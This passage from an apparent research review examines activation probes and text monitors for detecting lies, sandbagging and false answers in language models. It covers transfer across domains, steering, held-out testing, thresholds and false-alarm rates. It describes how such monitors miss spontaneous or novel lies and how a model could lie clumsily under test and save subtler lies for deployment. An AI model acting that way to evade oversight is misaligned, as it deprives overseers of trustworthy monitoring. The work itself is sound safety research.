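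This is good evidence that a model's activations contain information specific to each dataset. It is less clear that this information concerns truth, because a confounder could also separate true claims from false ones in only one dataset. Shared directions can also reflect confounders. For four of the truth types, Ying and colleagues had a language model turn true claims into false ones, sometimes by adding "not" and sometimes by changing a name or a number. The word "not" could therefore help a probe in all four. It can't explain the near-perfect scores, since many false claims don't contain it, but it may have made the sets look more alike.

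#### Erasing one kind of truth

The second method looks for directions that only some domains share. It uses LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting a chosen label. Ying and colleagues erased the true-or-false label for one domain, such as fictional claims, and applied the same change to the activations from every other domain. They then retrained all the probes and tested each one on every domain.

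Performance on the erased domain fell to chance, as it has to, but probes for the other domains remained nearly perfect on the domains they were trained on. This rules out the strictest version of the single-direction view, because if truth shifted the activations in exactly the same direction in every domain, erasing it from one would have erased it from all of them. The directions could still be similar, since a small difference can be enough for a new probe.

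Transfer between the remaining domains became uneven. Some probes still worked on some domains but failed completely on others, and the pattern of failures depended on which domain had been erased. Ying and colleagues fitted a model to the probes' scores in which every group of domains could share its own set of directions. The best fit gave the most weight to sets shared by three to six domains, rather than to a set shared by all domains or sets specific to one. The model assumes that a probe's performance is a simple sum over the directions it shares with the test domain, so its details are less certain than the finding that transfer failed unevenly.

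### Does the model use the general direction?

To test whether truth directions affect a model's answers, Ying and colleagues added directions from the projection experiment to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, using

log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

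Most directions specific to one domain increased this difference, by an average of 0.05, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction reduced it by an average of 0.07, which makes the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. These changes are small, but they were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model was already very confident of the correct answer.

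The helpful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong answer's probability more.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a sum of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones influence the model's answers. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring but not for making a model more truthful. But the experiment may not have been a fair test of the general direction, because all the questions were factual and the general direction also reflects sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so the sycophantic part may explain the general direction's poor result. Repeating the test on prompts that invite sycophancy would help settle this.

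Two other studies found a similar pattern. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a direction from TruthfulQA on held-out TruthfulQA questions. Adding it to Qwen2 7B's activations with different signs and strengths moved the error rate between 0.52 and 0.61, while random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. A direction trained on one kind of question can therefore influence answers to new questions of the same kind.

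In one of Jayabahu's models, which had instructions to lie to rivals, the best direction for reading the truth wasn't the best one for changing behaviour. The direction trained on both allies and rivals was much better for reading the truth than the one trained only on allies. But for rivals whose secret bit was 1, it moved the share of truthful answers only between 0.37 and 0.52, while the ally direction could move it anywhere from 0.16 to 0.93. The ally direction may simply have pushed the model towards one of its two answers, so it isn't necessarily what the model uses to represent truth.

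*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a truth direction that changes a model's behaviour, and distinguishes the features most closely aligned with that direction from the features responsible for its effect.

A monitor can work by detecting a signal that correlates with the failure, even if the model doesn't use that signal. But if the general truth direction is a sum of narrow ones, it may not cover a kind of falsehood absent from its training data.

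### A shared signal or a sum of separate ones

Ying and colleagues' main evidence for a general direction is that their probe trained on all domains did well on each. Every linear probe is a single direction, so the result proves that such a direction exists, but not that the domains have anything in common, because a sum of unrelated directions can also work on each of them.

In one hypothetical model, truth shifts a shared coordinate by 1 and a domain-specific coordinate by 3. In a second, truth shifts only the domain-specific coordinate, also by 3. Every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the AUROC of difference-of-means probes, calculated with the formula above.

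| Training domains | Tested on a training domain: shared signal / none | Tested on a new domain: shared signal / none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.62 / 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.50 |

With one or two training domains, the two models give nearly the same results on those domains but different results on a new one, and the difference grows as the training data become more varied. In the model with a shared signal, a probe trained on a single domain transfers badly because most of its weight is on the coordinate specific to that domain. This is what Ying and colleagues mean when they say a probe can miss a shared direction.

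The informative test is therefore to train a probe on several domains and test it on one that was left out. Ying and colleagues tested their all-domain probe only on domains in its training data. Azizian and colleagues did leave tasks out and found large drops, which favours a sum. Cho and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the same kind of test. They compared a probe trained only on TruthfulQA with one trained jointly on three datasets. The table gives each probe's average AUROC on datasets outside its training data, drawn from SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (factual claims).

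| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

A pure sum of unrelated directions wouldn't reach 0.91 on a new dataset, so at least in the larger models, these datasets share a signal that TruthfulQA alone didn't reveal. Cho and colleagues describe the earlier failure as "one of orientation, not of absence". GPT-2 gained little, but the cause is unclear because it was both the smallest model and the only one without instruction tuning.

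The comparison doesn't show how general the signal is. The single-dataset probes were all trained on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit confident mistakes. A probe trained only on CommonsenseQA might have done well on SciQ, in which case the improvement would come from one similar dataset and not from combining three. Comparing the joint probe with the best single-dataset probe would distinguish between these explanations.

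The shared signal may also be something other than truth. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether each answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "true" as the score, the AUROC on these three datasets was already 0.93 to 0.95. Someone else had written the wrong answers, as in Bao and colleagues' multiple-choice test, whereas Azizian and colleagues' probes had to find the model's own mistakes. Both results can be right if models have a common signal for "this answer looks wrong" that is weak or missing when they make the mistake themselves.

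One of Cho and colleagues' examples shows how easily a confounder can be mistaken for a separate truth direction. Their TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the TruthfulQA direction (absolute cosine 0.08). They conclude that HaluEval has its own correctness direction. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that word overlap alone does almost as well on HaluEval, so the direction may only reflect how the wrong answers are worded.

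Vicidomini offers evidence of shared structure that doesn't depend on probe transfer. In 14 small models, Vicidomini found a truth direction for each of many categories of fact and measured the angles between these directions. The pattern of angles was similar in every pair of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise. If a model's truth directions for different categories were unrelated, the models would not share a pattern. However, the facts were all simple, and the similarity could partly reflect which categories resemble each other in wording or subject.

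Poulis and colleagues found that the degree of overlap varies even within one model, depending on the layer, the task's difficulty and the prompt. Nobody has yet combined the necessary controls, which are leaving out a whole kind of failure, using the model's own outputs, and balancing the data so that plausibility and wording don't predict the label.

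## How should a monitor be trained and tested if it must transfer?

Training a monitor on data from many sources usually helps it transfer, but no published training method makes it reliable on every new kind of failure. A developer therefore also needs a test that predicts how the monitor will do on failures nobody has collected yet, which held-out examples from the training data can't do.

### Training on many datasets

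Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of training probes on varied data in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, including question answering, summarising and completing stories. They trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the other eight, which covered three types of task absent from training. The table gives average accuracy on those eight for Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%.

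| Training data | Logistic probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets from other types of task | 69% | 70% |
| All datasets, including the test datasets | 79% | 72% |

Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65% accuracy, a few points below the broadly trained probes. Training the probes on more types of task generally raised their accuracy, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

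Azizian and colleagues, by contrast, found that performance dropped sharply on a seventh task after training on six. Their more flexible mixture of neural networks did no better, even when they used the seventh task to choose its training settings.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Azizian and colleagues compared their probes with one trained on the target task, and by that standard Liu and colleagues' logistic probe also fell short, by ten percentage points. The studies also used different numbers of training datasets, and a collection of 41 is more likely than a collection of six to include one similar to the target. That similarity does seem to matter. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, the broadly trained logistic probe came within four points of one that had also trained on those sets. On a set of news summaries, it reached 64%, while the probe that had also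 trained on the summaries reached 90%. The 90% may be inflated, because GPT-4 probably wrote the false summaries and the probe could have learned its style.

A higher-capacity probe may help only when the training data are varied enough. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model to judge answers. The fine-tuned model transferred worse than a probe when trained on one type of task, but reached 78% when trained on all 14. A flexible detector trained on only a few sources can more easily fit features specific to those sources, which may be why Azizian and colleagues saw no gain from their mixture.

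Where the wrong answers came from could also explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues took wrong answers from answer options or had another model write them, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own mistakes, which are harder to detect. Nobody has repeated the 41-dataset experiment on a model's own mistakes.

The evidence that varied training data helps is weaker for lies. Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on half of their kinds of lie, and the detectors did poorly on new kinds. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' FIBS experiments, the amount of data mattered more than the number of families. Variety can also help one model and hurt a closely related one. When Cooney trained the Apollo probe with more varied instructions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

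#### Data or design

A developer who can foresee a particular shift can sometimes handle it by redesigning the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect misuse by users rather than failures of the model, but they also had trouble transferring. Probes trained on short prompts missed attacks hidden in prompts of up to a million tokens.

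| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 88% | 0% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added to training | 1% | 1% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 3% | 1% |

If a probe averages its scores over a million tokens of code, one harmful request barely changes the result. Using the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens fixes this without training on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. The redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

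Real failures may eventually supply a few training examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) finds that a few positive examples can be enough to train a probe if there are plenty of negative ones. However, one of its test tasks was spam detection, which is easy for current models. When the researchers had a language model write extra spam examples, some were nearly identical, so adding more generated examples may not add proportionally more variety.

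### Selecting principal components

Another approach is to keep the training data and restrict what the probe can read. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on 231 role-play responses and tested them on three other datasets from Apollo Research. In the first, a trader reports to a manager and may conceal insider trading. In the second, the trader denies it when asked, and in the third, a model sandbags.

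They first computed the principal components of the training activations. These are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and searched for a small subset that would transfer:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component in turn, refitting the probe's weights on the role-play data each time.
3. Keep the component that most improves AUROC on one part of the target dataset.
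4. Stop when no component adds more than 0.001, then score the probe on the rest of the target dataset.

The search kept 8 to 15 components on average. The table gives AUROC on the two harder datasets. On the trader's denials, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
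| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The probe that the search found performed nearly as well as one trained on the target failure, although its weights came entirely from role-play data. But the search requires labelled examples of the target failure, and a developer who has those can do slightly better by training on them directly. Role-play data can therefore yield a probe that transfers, but the search doesn't give developers a way to find it before they have examples of the target failure.

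Simple rules for choosing components didn't work either. The components with the most variance did far worse than those found by the search on both harder datasets. The components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, so the probe was relying mainly on features specific to role-play.

Yoo and Skapars used no target data when they selected components with a language model. For each component, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received a 6 twice, which was the highest rating given. One of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, while a component that contrasted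 talk of medical leave with talk of project status got a 3.

This recovered 78% of the search's improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. The sandbagging gap may be partly due to a confounder, because most of the sandbagged answers in Apollo's data are about hazardous subjects. A search guided by the target's labels could favour components that detect hazardous subjects, while a language model given only role-play examples could not. The method looks promising, but the evidence comes from one small model, one layer and one training dataset.

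### One broad probe or several narrow ones

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues for a separate probe for each threat, an approach that depends on knowing which type of deception to expect. Some matched probes were almost perfect on datasets generated for a single type of deception, with AUROCs of 0.999 for evasion and 0.993 for hoaxes. But many of the other probes also scored highly on these datasets. The researchers suggest that the probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent, so a matched probe's high score doesn't prove that the matching was necessary.

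An operator who doesn't know which lie to expect could run all the probes and respond to any alarm, but the false alarms add up. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest replies independently, at least one of them flags

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

of honest replies. To hold the total near 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%, which would make it miss more lies. Probes that tend to fire together cause fewer extra false alarms, but they also add less coverage.

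The operator could instead use a probe only where it works, as EleutherAI did in the July 2026 contest by limiting its one linear probe to certain transcripts with tool use. This requires the developer to know already where the probe is reliable, which takes labelled examples from several settings. The team also removed an obvious confounder from the training data. The model had been told to lie in both classes, but it obeyed in one and stayed honest in the other, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the instruction.

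The probe's own confidence can also determine when to rely on it. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining prompts to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model brought the error rate below that of either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large. This arrangement wouldn't protect against inversion, because an inverted probe can give a new kind of lie a score that marks it as clearly safe, so the lie would never be sent to the language model.

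### Holding out whole kinds of failure

To test transfer, developers should leave every example of one kind of failure out of training, test on that kind, and repeat for each kind. They must also choose the layer, the tokens and the type of probe without using examples of the held-out kind. Otherwise the test measures how well they adapted the monitor to a failure they had already seen.

They should then report a separate score for each kind, because pooling can hide a near-total failure. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on Llama 3.3 70B. Of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the test data, 2,806 followed an instruction to deceive and only 122 were spontaneous. A detector that was perfect on the instructed lies and no better than chance on the spontaneous ones would score

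(2,806 + 0.5 × 122) / 2,928 ≈ 0.98

The real detector came close to this, flagging only 2% of the spontaneous lies at the threshold the researchers used. They don't take the low rate as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. But subtle, spontaneous lies are the ones a developer would most want to catch.

Cooney argues for going further by having one team build models that lie while another tries to detect the lies at an acceptable rate of false alarms. The first team could also train its models against the detectors. Cooney hasn't run such a contest. One weakness is that a model could recognise the test, lie clumsily in it, and save its subtler lies for real use.

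### Choosing the honest examples

A lie detector's test set should include honest errors, labelled as honest. Developers can find them by asking a model each question several times in neutral conditions, as Ren and colleagues do to test belief. A wrong answer is an honest error if the model always gets the question wrong in those conditions, and a lie if the model always gets it right there but answers wrongly under pressure. If the detector flags honest errors as often as lies, its alarms may still be useful, but they aren't evidence of an intent to deceive.

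Falsehoods that a model openly announces need their own group. EleutherAI describes an example from Liars' Bench in which the model correctly says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie, although the reply wouldn't fool anyone. A detector could also flag the reply based on the announcement alone.

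Both classes of examples should come from the same model. Otherwise a detector can succeed by recognising each model's writing, as Lin and colleagues' text classifier did. The prompts should also match as far as possible.

A classifier that uses only surface features of the text can reveal remaining differences. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applied one to 15 truthfulness datasets. The classifier scored 0.973 on HaluEval's questions and 0.821 on MedHallu, a set of medical answers, but 0.525 on BoolQ and 0.509 on PIQA. A probe's score of 0.95 on HaluEval would therefore be weak evidence that it detects falsehood, while the same score on PIQA would be stronger evidence.

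### Comparing with self-report and a text monitor

Asking the model whether it lied is the easiest baseline to run, but how well it works depends heavily on the model. Cooney asked three models about four hidden behaviours that none of them had been trained to show. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions for each behaviour, while the two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Beating self-report on Llama is therefore much weaker evidence for a monitor than beating it on Qwen.

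The text monitor should be as good as the developers can make it. On Notus, the harder validation set in the July contest, the organisers' text-based judge did little better than chance. EleutherAI reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.92 without activations, using a judge with only 9 billion parameters. This judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then rewrote that reply as a list of plain claims. Finally, it chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the order of the options swapped. A probe scoring 0.75 on Notus would have been far better than the organisers' judge but clearly worse than EleutherAI's.

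### Fixing the threshold before the test

A monitor can usually score lies higher than honest responses and still flag none of them. One of the contest organisers' baselines was a version of Cooney's Did-You-Lie probe. On Qwen's responses in the Iris validation set, it had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500, which is chance level.

Suppose a probe gives lies scores between 0.2 and 0.4 and honest replies scores between 0.1 and 0.3. It ranks lies above honest replies fairly well, but with the threshold at 0.5 it flags nothing. A threshold of 0.25 would work better, but the operator would need labelled examples of these lies to know that. A fair test therefore sets the threshold using only data available before deployment. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold on harmless prompts unrelated to coding and then tested on harmless coding prompts, so the test included a shift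 like the one they expected in use.

The threshold should also be set from scores for the same unit that triggers an alarm. In Cooney's replication of Apollo Research's probe, the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies, which was apparently an error. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds for whole interactions, because one false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless replies independently, a harmless session of 50 replies has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

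Statistical methods can make a threshold more cautious, but they can't fix a poor ranking. Azizian and colleagues tried conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold that limits how often a given error occurs. They wanted their correctness probes to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a task they hadn't been trained on.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile across tasks | Correct answers accepted, average |
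|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the limit on average but not on every task, because its guarantee applies only when new answers resemble the labelled ones. The version for multiple tasks was much better at rejecting wrong answers, but it also rejected about three-quarters of the correct ones.

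### When failures are rare

Suppose a monitor catches 94% of lies and flags 3% of honest replies, the rates of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe in their best-controlled comparison. If it checks 100,000 replies and one in 1,000 is a lie, the counts are:

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 94 |
| Honest replies | 99,900 | 2,997 |

Only 94 of the 3,091 alarms, about 3%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag at most about 0.09% of honest replies while still catching 94% of the lies.

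Small test sets can't show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. A monitor that raises no false alarms on n honest replies could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so the test needs about 3,000 honest replies without a false alarm. The contest's datasets had only 400 replies each. The honest replies should also resemble those the monitor will see in use, since false-alarm rates can change with the setting as much as detection rates do.

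A second monitor can reduce the alarms to a manageable number. If a text monitor rechecks the 3,091 flagged replies, catches 90% of the lies among them and flags 3% of the honest ones, about 85 lies and 90 honest replies remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, so developers should measure the second monitor's error rates on replies the first has already flagged.
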